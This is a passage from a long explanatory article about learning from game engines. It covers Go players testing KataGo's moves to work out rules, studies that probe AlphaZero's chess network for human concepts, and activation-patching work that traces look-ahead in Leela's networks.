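Here S is Black's lead after each move.

| Position | Connection | Right side | D |
|---|---|---|---|
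| Original | +2.0 | −7.0 | 9.0 |
| Upper-right stone moved off the ladder's path | +2.5 | +4.0 | −1.5 |
| An unrelated White stone moved instead | +1.5 | −7.5 | 9.0 |

Once the ladder works, Black no longer needs the connection, and playing on the right side becomes the better move. In the last row, which is a control, moving an unrelated stone leaves D where it was, so the engine isn't just reacting to any change on the board.

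Finally, the student states a rule. "Always connect before taking a big open side" is too broad, because the second row is a counterexample. A better version is "connect first if White can cut and the ladder against the cutting stone fails". The student then collects ten new positions with a possible cut, writes down a prediction for each, and checks them with the engine. Suppose seven predictions are right, and in the other three Black would lose only one or two stones to the cut, and the engine's top move gives them up. The rule then needs another condition: the stones at risk must be worth more than the open side.

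The new positions should be similar but not identical. A player called Knotwilg makes this point in Sascha's forum thread *Introducing SensAI Go* (2024). To practise invading large frameworks, Knotwilg suggests collecting professional games that contain them, working on one with an engine, and applying the lesson to the next. Repeating one position would train memory instead.

Testing alternative moves is slow. Egri-Nagy found that reviewing a game could take up to twice as long as playing it, mostly because of the variations he checked. Few people will go through every step for more than one or two moves a game.

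### Do the reasons need words?

Players disagree about whether learners need to put reasons into words, as the student in the example does. Sascha had proposed training with an engine that signals during the game whether a move was good, in the hope that players would absorb the feedback without explanations. Knotwilg liked the idea. He accepts that books help novices and many amateurs, but thinks that beyond a certain level, perhaps amateur 5 dan, putting things into words slows learning. He writes that professionals say little when they review a game and mostly lay out sequences. Sascha adds that words are too slow during play, when a player dismisses perhaps 95% of the legal moves by feel.

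Robert Jasiek, who writes Go theory, disagrees completely. He argues that professionals who say little to each other may still reason explicitly to themselves, and that a review without explanations may just be weak teaching. He considers looking at an engine's sequence only a first step, and finds working out explicit theory from it far more effective. After studying openings with an engine for half a year, he counted seven new principles. This shows that a person can derive general rules from an engine that doesn't provide any, but it doesn't show that following those rules wins games.

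John Fairbairn, another participant, thinks professionals are communicating in shorthand. One of them can say "the hane looks good" (a hane is a move that bends around an enemy stone) and the others know he means a move thirteen plays into the sequence, because they share the same sense of how play will continue. If Fairbairn is right, the quiet reviews that Knotwilg describes depend on a background that most students don't have.

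Törmänen's own history is also evidence against Knotwilg's threshold. Until 2012, he usually couldn't give his Japanese teacher a reason for a move because he had chosen it by gut feeling and some inconclusive reading. During his later training in Japan, his teacher kept questioning him, and he learned to explain the game in terms of plans. He found that this made his reviews with other professionals quicker and more precise. This is only one person's recollection, but he was already well above the level at which words are supposed to hinder a player.

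In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale points out that Go players memorise local sequences called joseki, usually in a corner, rather than whole-board positions. The rest of the board is therefore different almost every time. Morse told Lantz that players have learned from engines that any joseki can stop early because of what is happening elsewhere on the board. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen warn that if an opponent deviates even once, a player who has only memorised the moves may not know what to play next.

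Memorizing sequences can still help a lot. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how KataGo opened the second game with a notoriously long joseki. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Törmänen had recommended a 49-move joseki for the same purpose in 2020, but noted that an opponent can avoid it.

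In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, '공존'에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 '동행'이 답이다* (2026), Shin says that leading players have memorised most of the engine's preferred moves, and that the best results go to those who digest them and make them their own. In Segye Ilbo's *'인간은 끝났다'던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 '인간의 반격'* (2026), Lee Chang-ho, a champion of an earlier generation, similarly advises players to think about why the engine's move arose instead of just following it.

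Neither of them says that the reason has to be put into words. The Korean national coach, Mok Jin-seok, says in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* that Shin "absorbs its moves better than other pros", which could describe either kind of learning. A player might adapt correctly to a new position by feel, so the failures of rote memory are not enough to support Jasiek's claim. The two-group comparison behind Michie's ultra-strong criterion could test the claim, with one group writing rules and the other only playing through sequences. Without such a trial, the best argument for words is probably that players can test a written rule on the next position and find it wrong, which is hard to do with a vague feeling.

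### Where the method breaks down

In the worked example the refutation was long but forced, so the student could follow it to the end. Many refutations branch at every move and lead to a slightly better position rather than a capture. Even the best players get stuck on these, because playing a line out further doesn't help someone who can't judge the final position. Morse thinks Shin read sequences better than KataGo did in their match. But Shin could follow two lines to the end, find himself winning by 7 to 9 points in both, and still not know which was better.

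A deep refutation may not be worth learning. In Sascha's thread, a player called kvasir complains that engines often go "down the rabbit hole" when a simple solution would work better in practice, and that the weaker the players are, the less well engine evaluations fit their games. A contributor to the forum discussion *I've been using AI to review my games for a while* warns that a move whose logic you can't follow may make you play worse because you start to doubt your judgement.

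Nearly equal moves cause a different problem, because a player can fall behind without making a mistake large enough to investigate. Törmänen published KataGo's assessment of his first 17 moves as Black in a game against it. He lost 2.3 points in total, but no more than 0.5 on any single move and nothing on seven of them. He believed his moves were strategically and tactically sound. He and Egri-Nagy write that the engine's moves may be just a little better each time, for reasons that depend on the whole board.

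Small score gaps between moves can also change from one search to the next. When Egri-Nagy and Törmänen restarted a search from the same position, the engine sometimes recommended a different move, and a better option could emerge even after millions of visits. A student who explains why A beats B by 0.2 points may be explaining a difference that disappears on the next run. The contributor who warned about confusing moves ignores mistakes of less than 2 or 3 points, and the reader who replied to Törmänen looks only at losses of 3 points or more. It also makes sense to rerun the search before looking for a reason.

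The hardest mistake to notice is a false reason that fits the results. In the example, the student concluded that White's upper-right stone mattered because it broke the ladder. But the stone is also near the right side, so it may have mattered only because it made Black's move there less valuable, which would also explain the first two rows of the table. To separate the two explanations, the student could leave the upper-right stone off the ladder's path and put a White stone in the centre, where it blocks the ladder but is far from the right side. The student can keep the ladder explanation if D returns to around 9, but should drop it if D stays near −1.5.

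Even a correct reason can give a false sense of progress. Another commenter on Ashe's essay compares recognising a good move to checking a mathematical proof, which is much easier than constructing one. The connection may seem obvious once the engine has shown it, but the student hasn't yet found such a move unaided. The ten new positions test that ability only if the student chooses a move in each before seeing the engine's. They are a better test if some contain no cut, because the student then has to notice when the rule applies.

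## Finding known human concepts inside the network

A student can work out by testing moves that a failing ladder explains the engine's choice, but not whether the network computes anything like "the ladder fails". Researchers with access to the network can look for such concepts in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a human concept from the activations.

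In 2021 McGrath and colleagues applied probes to AlphaZero's chess network. Earlier researchers had found recognisable concepts in networks that handle images or language, but those networks had learned from human-made data. AlphaZero had trained without any human games, so any human concept in its network must have come from chess itself. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2022.

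### Training a probe

A concept, in this work, is any rule that turns a position into a number. "Has the bishop pair" gives 1 if the player still has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Mobility gives a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. McGrath and colleagues took mobility and their other broad concepts from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8. They wrote another 116 narrower ones themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned. The procedure then went as follows:

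1. They drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and set aside separate positions for training and testing. A graded concept such as mobility had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions.
2. They computed the value of every concept in every position.
3. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations at every layer. They repeated this with checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points during its million training steps.
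4. They trained a new probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint.
5. They scored each probe on the test positions.

The probe for a graded concept is a weighted sum of the activations z, plus a constant:

g(z) = w · z + b

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the probe has learned the weights 0.8, 0 and −0.3 and the constant 0.1. For a position with activations of 2, 5 and 1, the probe predicts (0.8 × 2) + (0 × 5) − (0.3 × 1) + 0.1 = 1.4. If Stockfish's mobility score for that position is 1.5, the prediction is off by only 0.1.

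Training chooses w and b to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

Here cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. The first term is the average squared error. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on this sum. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues wanted a probe this simple because a more powerful one might learn to calculate king safety by itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about AlphaZero.

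The score on the test positions is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as it would be from guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the test set holds equal numbers of each answer and the score is twice the share of correct answers, minus one. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

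A probe can draw on thousands of activations at each layer, so it might do well for reasons unrelated to chess. The study therefore had two controls. In one, the probe had to predict random numbers attached to the positions, which shows whether it can fit arbitrary labels. In the other, it worked from the network's raw input. The input already contains everything about the position, so the layers can only put that information into a more usable form. If a probe predicts king safety well from layer 10 but poorly from the input, the layers in between have made that information easier to extract.

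### What AlphaZero's network contains

Probes predicted many concepts far more accurately from the trained AlphaZero network's layers than from its input. The most surprising case was Stockfish 8's total evaluation, which a simple weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations largely reproduced even though the two engines arrived at their evaluations in completely different ways. After ten layers, r² was above 0.75 from training step 64,000 onwards.

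McGrath and colleagues also looked at where the probe for the total evaluation was most wrong. In 12 of the most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. These errors came from a real difference between the engines. Stockfish's search plays out exchanges of pieces before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation can ignore the capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the capture.

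Concepts also appear at different depths. Scores for "is the player in check?" and "can the player capture the queen?" rise over the first several layers. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a bishop's move along a whole diagonal. The score for "could the opponent give checkmate in one move?" keeps rising throughout the network. Detecting this threat requires considering the opponent's next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

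By contrast, probes for Stockfish's material, threat and imbalance scores (imbalance rewards particular combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) did best at an early layer in well-trained networks. Their accuracy then fell sharply, so examining only the last layer would have missed this information. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use the information and discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

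Some concepts never scored well, and many of these involved pawns. This may be partly because a position usually has more pawns than other pieces, and the penalty on weights keeps the probe from using a weight for each. A low score can therefore reflect a limit of the probe. There is also no r² value above which a concept is definitely present. Comparisons between layers and checkpoints are more convincing than any single score, and a second training run of AlphaZero gave very similar results.

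### The order of learning

McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts best predict AlphaZero's value at each checkpoint. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values for a position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights had settled near the conventional piece values by step 128,000. So AlphaZero arrived, without being told, at roughly what every beginner learns about how many pawns a rook is worth.

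When the list included Stockfish's broader concepts, material began to matter at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many concepts in the network's layers. Conventional openings emerged in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. Over roughly the next 30,000 steps, it came to favour the two most popular moves, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares.

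Before he saw any of these measurements, Kramnik assessed the same period using 100 games from each of three matches between successive checkpoints. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges. In his view, the 64,000-step version improved mainly in evaluating king safety and long-term sacrifices, and the 128,000-step version predicted more accurately which attacks would work. This is one expert's impression of a sample, but the order matches the regression, with material first and king safety second.

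Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all of which theory considers balanced, and the checkpoints played 100 games from each. The 64,000-step version was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version in the sharp openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and it is weak, because if positional skill arrived later, the gap between the two gains should have closed in the second comparison. Instead it grew slightly, from 22 points to 29. Quiet openings also led to more draws, which may hide some difference in strength.

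AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves and narrowed them down during training, whereas human players started with few and added more over the centuries. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 began with the king's pawn. McGrath and colleagues measured the spread of first moves in bits, where 20 equally likely moves give 4.32 and a single certain move gives 0. In human games, the figure rose from 0.33 before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. In three training runs of AlphaZero, it fell from 4.32 to between 2.76 and 3.02.

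The runs also differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave around 90% of the policy to the Berlin Defence, a reply that Kramnik had made fashionable and that players had long considered slightly inferior. The other two gave it less than 8% and preferred the traditional pawn move. There is little difference between the two replies in opening theory. The preference depended on the random numbers each run's training started from, so a student would have been wrong to take it as a discovery about chess. Hobson gave a similar warning in the discussion of Filan's challenge.

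### King safety in Stockfish's network

When a probe fails, the concept may be missing from the network, or the researchers' formula for it may be poor. Researchers can use Stockfish to tell which, because for several years it contained both a handwritten evaluation and a neural one. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two evaluations in version 14.1 on 100,000 positions from a data set generated by Leela.

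Pálsson and Björnsson first tested how well the handwritten terms predict the network's score, without looking inside the network. They measured each concept's contribution by its Shapley value, which here is the average gain in r² from adding the concept to the prediction, over all combinations of the other concepts. Material had the highest value for both evaluations, at 0.41 for the network and 0.57 for the handwritten version. Passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing, counted for slightly more in the network. King safety counted for less, at 0.019 in the network and 0.086 in the handwritten version. They write that the handwritten terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's scores, but the terms' Shapley values add up to about 0.75, so the overall level of agreement is uncertain.

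They then probed the input and the first hidden layer, and every concept was easier to read from the layer than from the input. The largest contrast was between "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endings that are hard to win, and "space", which counts safe squares in the centre. Winnable became more than four times as readable, while space hardly changed. The network also relies much more on winnable than on space.

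King safety generally scored low here too. But when Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, the network's assessment of attacks on the king was more realistic. The handwritten evaluation often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once but achieve little. The network must therefore assess danger to the king in some way that doesn't match the handwritten formula. From the probe alone, the researchers might have concluded that the stronger evaluation gave less weight to king safety.

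The network also recognised forks (one piece attacking two), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, without any search. It has no policy output, so a network can recognise tactics without learning move probabilities. AlphaZero alone couldn't have shown this, because it does learn them.

### Deeper layers and unfamiliar starting positions

Some scores drop in AlphaZero's later layers, which raises the possibility that networks start from human ideas and then abandon them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens in a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters. It reads the position as a string of characters and picks a move without search. In standard chess it plays at about 2750 Elo, the level of the world's best human players.

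Lomasov and colleagues used six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). For standard chess, they took labelled positions from a published test suite. They also had experts label 240 positions, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. Players can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960, but outposts and central control work as usual. The transformer plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, at closer to an amateur's level.

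They tried three kinds of probe. The most accurate looked for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept rank above those without it. The table gives its accuracy after training on standard chess, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
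| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues summarise the loss in accuracy as 10–20% and conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. Their figures for all three probes show losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 7.6. For the probe in the table, accuracy on Chess960 is still well above guessing. The loss may also come from the probe. For example, if a strong knight outpost usually goes with a castled king in standard chess, a probe could pick up on the castled king and then fail in Chess960, even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games.

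Training the probe on Chess960 itself would test this. Lomasov and colleagues did so, and for several concepts it performed even worse than the probe trained on standard chess. They suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to interpret. But they had only 40 positions for each concept, and so little training data could fully explain the result.

The study's other main finding is that probe accuracy was lower in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. For standard chess, accuracy was about 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 and typically 50–65% in layer 15. They describe the later layers as "alien" and see a conflict between playing well and using human concepts.

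In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style engine for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. They looked for patterns such as the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other to keep the connection. Probes detected a pattern best in the last layers when completing it was enough to win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful only for later.

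All six concepts in the transformer study are long-term. They may fade because the last layers are devoted to choosing a move, as the Hex result would suggest. AlphaZero's material score also faded while its mate threats became clearer. A concept that fades by layer 15 may already have influenced the move. Lomasov and colleagues report no control on the raw input, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy at layer 2 comes from the network's computation.

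### Whether the engine uses what a probe can read

Finding that a probe can read king safety in the network doesn't show that the engine chose a move because of king safety. A probe can count the pieces from AlphaZero's raw input, before the network has calculated anything, so a concept can be readable without the network using it.

A linear probe can also appear to find one concept when the network computes only a related one. For example, suppose a network computes how many enemy pieces are near the king, but doesn't account for weak squares or the pawns in front of the king. If that count has a correlation of 0.9 with Stockfish's king-safety score, a linear probe for the score would reach an r² of 0.9², or 0.81. Testing on new positions wouldn't expose the mistake, because the count and the score are correlated there too.

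The regression on AlphaZero's value doesn't show whether the network calculates material internally either. The player with more material tends to win, so any good evaluator's output will rise with material, however it is calculated.

Lovering and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network uses the concepts it represents. They first added a control to their probes. For each board, they made a scrambled copy by moving every cell to a new place according to a fixed rule, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted a probe's accuracy on scrambled boards from its accuracy on real ones. The two patterns for ladders (in Hex, a race along an edge) were easy to detect even on scrambled boards, so a high raw accuracy for them would have been weak evidence that the network had learned them.

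Lovering and colleagues then built positions in which the engine had to use the concept or lose. In the bridge test, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain and attacks one of the bridge's two empty cells, so the engine must play in the other. By the end of training, the engine could win with all seven helpful patterns. They concede that it might be following a cruder rule, such as "block a chain that is about to win", because all these tests involved such a chain.

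The engine did less well with dead cells, empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests, and probes detected them less accurately than most other patterns. Like AlphaGo's slack-looking moves, these wasted moves made no difference to the result when the engine had already secured a win. Recognizing dead cells would matter much more to a person who wants to finish a game cleanly.

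During training, the engine's play on the test positions began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Search seems to find the saving move first, and the network then learns the pattern by imitating search. So an engine can play by a concept for a while before a probe can find it in the network. Probe results alone therefore don't prove that an engine uses a concept or that it lacks one.

Neither Lovering and colleagues nor McGrath and colleagues showed that an error in representing a concept leads to an error in play. To show this, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the activations and seeing whether the move changes. Intervening is awkward because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen away changes both whether it can be captured and whether the king is in check.

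### Concepts that nobody has listed

A probe needs labelled positions, so someone must define the concept before searching for it. McGrath and colleagues could find mobility because a Stockfish programmer had written a formula for it. If AlphaZero groups positions by a property that no player has noticed, there is no formula for labelling positions and so nothing to train a probe on. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues object on similar grounds to studying the machine only through human knowledge.

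The gap probably matters most where the engine is better than people. Even if a probe could perfectly recover Stockfish 8's evaluation from AlphaZero's network, it would show only that the network contains the evaluation of an engine AlphaZero beat. AlphaZero's advantage could come from concepts the researchers didn't list, from better weights for familiar ones, or from how it combines them.

In a preliminary analysis without labels, McGrath and colleagues broke each layer's activations down into 36 recurring patterns and drew these on the board to see if they could recognise any. One pattern in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square. Others trace possible diagonal moves. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

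Known concepts still matter for whether anyone can explain an engine faithfully. If the network contained nothing like king safety or material, explaining its choices in those terms would be inventing a reason afterwards, even if the explanation helped a student. The probes show that the network contains something like at least some of these concepts. They are also relevant to the suggestion, made in reply to Filan, that a bot's knowledge might be a sum of 20,000 tiny features that nobody could compress. Because of the penalty on weights, the successful probes needed only a small fraction of a layer's activations, so the information about these particular concepts is fairly compact. The network might still combine them with thousands of others when it produces a value such as 0.58.

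## Tracing how the network computes a move

To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change some activations partway through the calculation and let the network finish. If the move changes, those activations helped determine the original move, at least in that position.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement activations come from a second, slightly different position:

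1. Run the network on a position and record the probability of the best move.
2. Alter the position slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, so that this move is no longer good. Run the network on the altered position and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original position again, but overwrite the activations at one place in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the best move's new probability.

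If overwriting the activations makes the move's probability fall sharply, the choice depended on information they carried. If the probability hardly changes, the choice didn't depend on them, or the same information was available elsewhere in the network. Repeating the test at every place and layer shows where the important information is at each stage.

Researchers usually measure the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a few percentage points mean more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. On this scale, a fall from 99% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 16%.

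*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) used patching to investigate whether Leela Chess Zero's network represents future moves before any search begins, or instead relies on rules of thumb about the current position, such as "a knight attacking two pieces is usually well placed."

The researchers studied the policy alone, with search switched off. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller Leela network, has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. A move's final score depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A researcher can therefore patch one square at a time and have some idea of what the result means.

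### The square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They dropped a puzzle if a tiny version of Leela gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if the full network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

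The researchers chose the alterations in a similar way. For each position, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing one or moving a piece. They kept the variants that ruined the best move according to the full network but barely changed the tiny network's evaluation. A variant that simply let an enemy pawn capture the moving piece would have been useless, because even a crude network responds to that.

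In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The altered position differed only on h6, so patching that square necessarily had the largest effect in an early layer. In a middle layer, the most important square was h4, where the rook lands on the third of these moves. In a late layer, it was g6, where the knight is about to go.

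The same pattern held on average over the whole set. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set aside the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect from any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why.

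### Heads that carry the information

Information about h4 can affect a knight move to g6 only if the network carries it from one square to the other. In a transformer, components called attention heads do this. For each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much one square's list of numbers takes from the other's. Leela's network has 360 heads.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. It often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first's, which in the example means from h4 to g6. When they set only the attention weight that carries this information to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together did much less.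 This is a large effect for one of the about 1.5 million such weights the network computes for each position, but in most puzzles the effect was smaller, and other routes must matter too.

They also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could work out what the rook would attack from its landing square. To test this, they blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that square. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

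Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square. Instead of taking a weighted sum, it compares the activations on two squares:

score(y) = h_yᵀ W h_t

t is the square where the first move lands, y is a candidate for the third move, h stands for a square's activations, and W is what the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

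Together the experiments make a good case that the network looks ahead, because they identify where the information is stored, how it moves and what it contains. But they cover a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle and say they can't describe the algorithm precisely.

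### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to later moves in the same network. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles, and the seventh move's had a faint effect. The fifth move's effect varied with the pattern of captures, from strong when the opponent recaptured on the solver's square twice in a row to barely visible when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. L12H12 was most active in puzzles that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer was more active in those that don't.

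Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about 50%. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. So the network seems to compare continuations, which is closer to what a search does. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

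### How the preferred move changes across layers

Researchers can also read a move from each layer by skipping the later layers and passing the activations to the policy output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) did this with Leela and had the resulting policies play each other. The rating rose only from 993 Elo at layer 5 to 1117 at layer 11, then reached 2268 for the full network.

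The moves ranked highest at each layer don't converge steadily on the final choice. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers ranked greedy captures highest, layer 9 a check, and layer 12 a quiet rook move. All of these moves lose, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output ranks another move higher. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3%. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found still operates in these positions, though its effects are somewhat smaller.

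Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers have a bias towards safe moves. To measure this, they calculated how much each layer's policy tends to change one of Stockfish 8's handwritten scores, c:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then shifted the network's activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

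This shows that the bias affects the choice of move, because pushing in random directions helped much less. The result is weaker evidence that the late layers discard a solution already found, because with the same push the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from bolder play, which puzzles tend to reward.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

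In Go, a simpler calculation to trace is whether a ladder works. A ladder is a zigzag chase that fails if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, stands in its path. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela writes that reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves, so it matters whether the network can evaluate one without search.

In 2023, researchers investigated this in Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero. KataGo would have been a poor choice because its input already includes whether ladders work. They made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. Without one, the policy gave the move that continues the ladder 39.7% on average. With one, it gave 3.4%. (These are averages on a logarithmic scale.)

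They then copied activations from the board with a breaker to the board without one, and measured how much of the gap this closed:

effect = (L_patched − L_clear) / (L_blocked − L_clear)

L is the logarithm of the move's probability. An effect of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means the network treated the clear ladder as fully blocked.

Leela Zero's network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which would lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. Information can travel only two points per layer in each direction, so a distant breaker can't affect the ladder move immediately. Channel 118 registers the breaker about as early as the network's design permits.

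Channel 118 probably records something simpler about stones along a diagonal than whether there is a ladder, and other parts of the network determine whether that matters. Its values hardly changed when the researchers moved a black stone to remove the ladder. It also handles only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run. When the researchers tried to trace how the channel gets its values, they found 154 contributing combinations of layer and channel, which together accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

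### How much of a network researchers have traced

All these results concern selected positions and a few components. Jenner and colleagues assign a role to 79 of 360 heads, and the piece-movement heads probably have other roles too. Several later projects aim for complete coverage.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at whatever rating the user sets. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the heads' contributions towards later layers, by an average of 0.88 of a layer for knight forks that attack king and queen and a little over half a layer for forks by other pieces. One early head contributed a steady amount throughout, while the combined contribution of two later heads grew to 30% of the total on knight forks. An account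 of which heads matter at one rating may therefore be wrong at another. The measurements show how much each head matters for a given move, but only a few heads have even a tentative interpretation.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a complete Leela policy network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. A single number in the activations usually reflects many things at once, so they trained simplified replacements for both main parts of every layer. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. They hope each feature stands for one thing, such as "a bishop controls this square".

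With 15 layers, this gives about 490,000 features. Lin and colleagues list 21 that they checked against explicit rules, and say some others remain difficult to interpret. The replacements are also approximate. They reproduce more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, so they may miss a substantial part of it in the worst layers. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a similar analysis of Maia-3, which found many features that correspond to chess concepts.

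None of this work traces how a full engine uses search to choose a move. Even a complete account of the network would explain only the individual evaluations in the search tree, and the reader would still have to make sense of the tree itself.

### Understanding the engine and understanding the game

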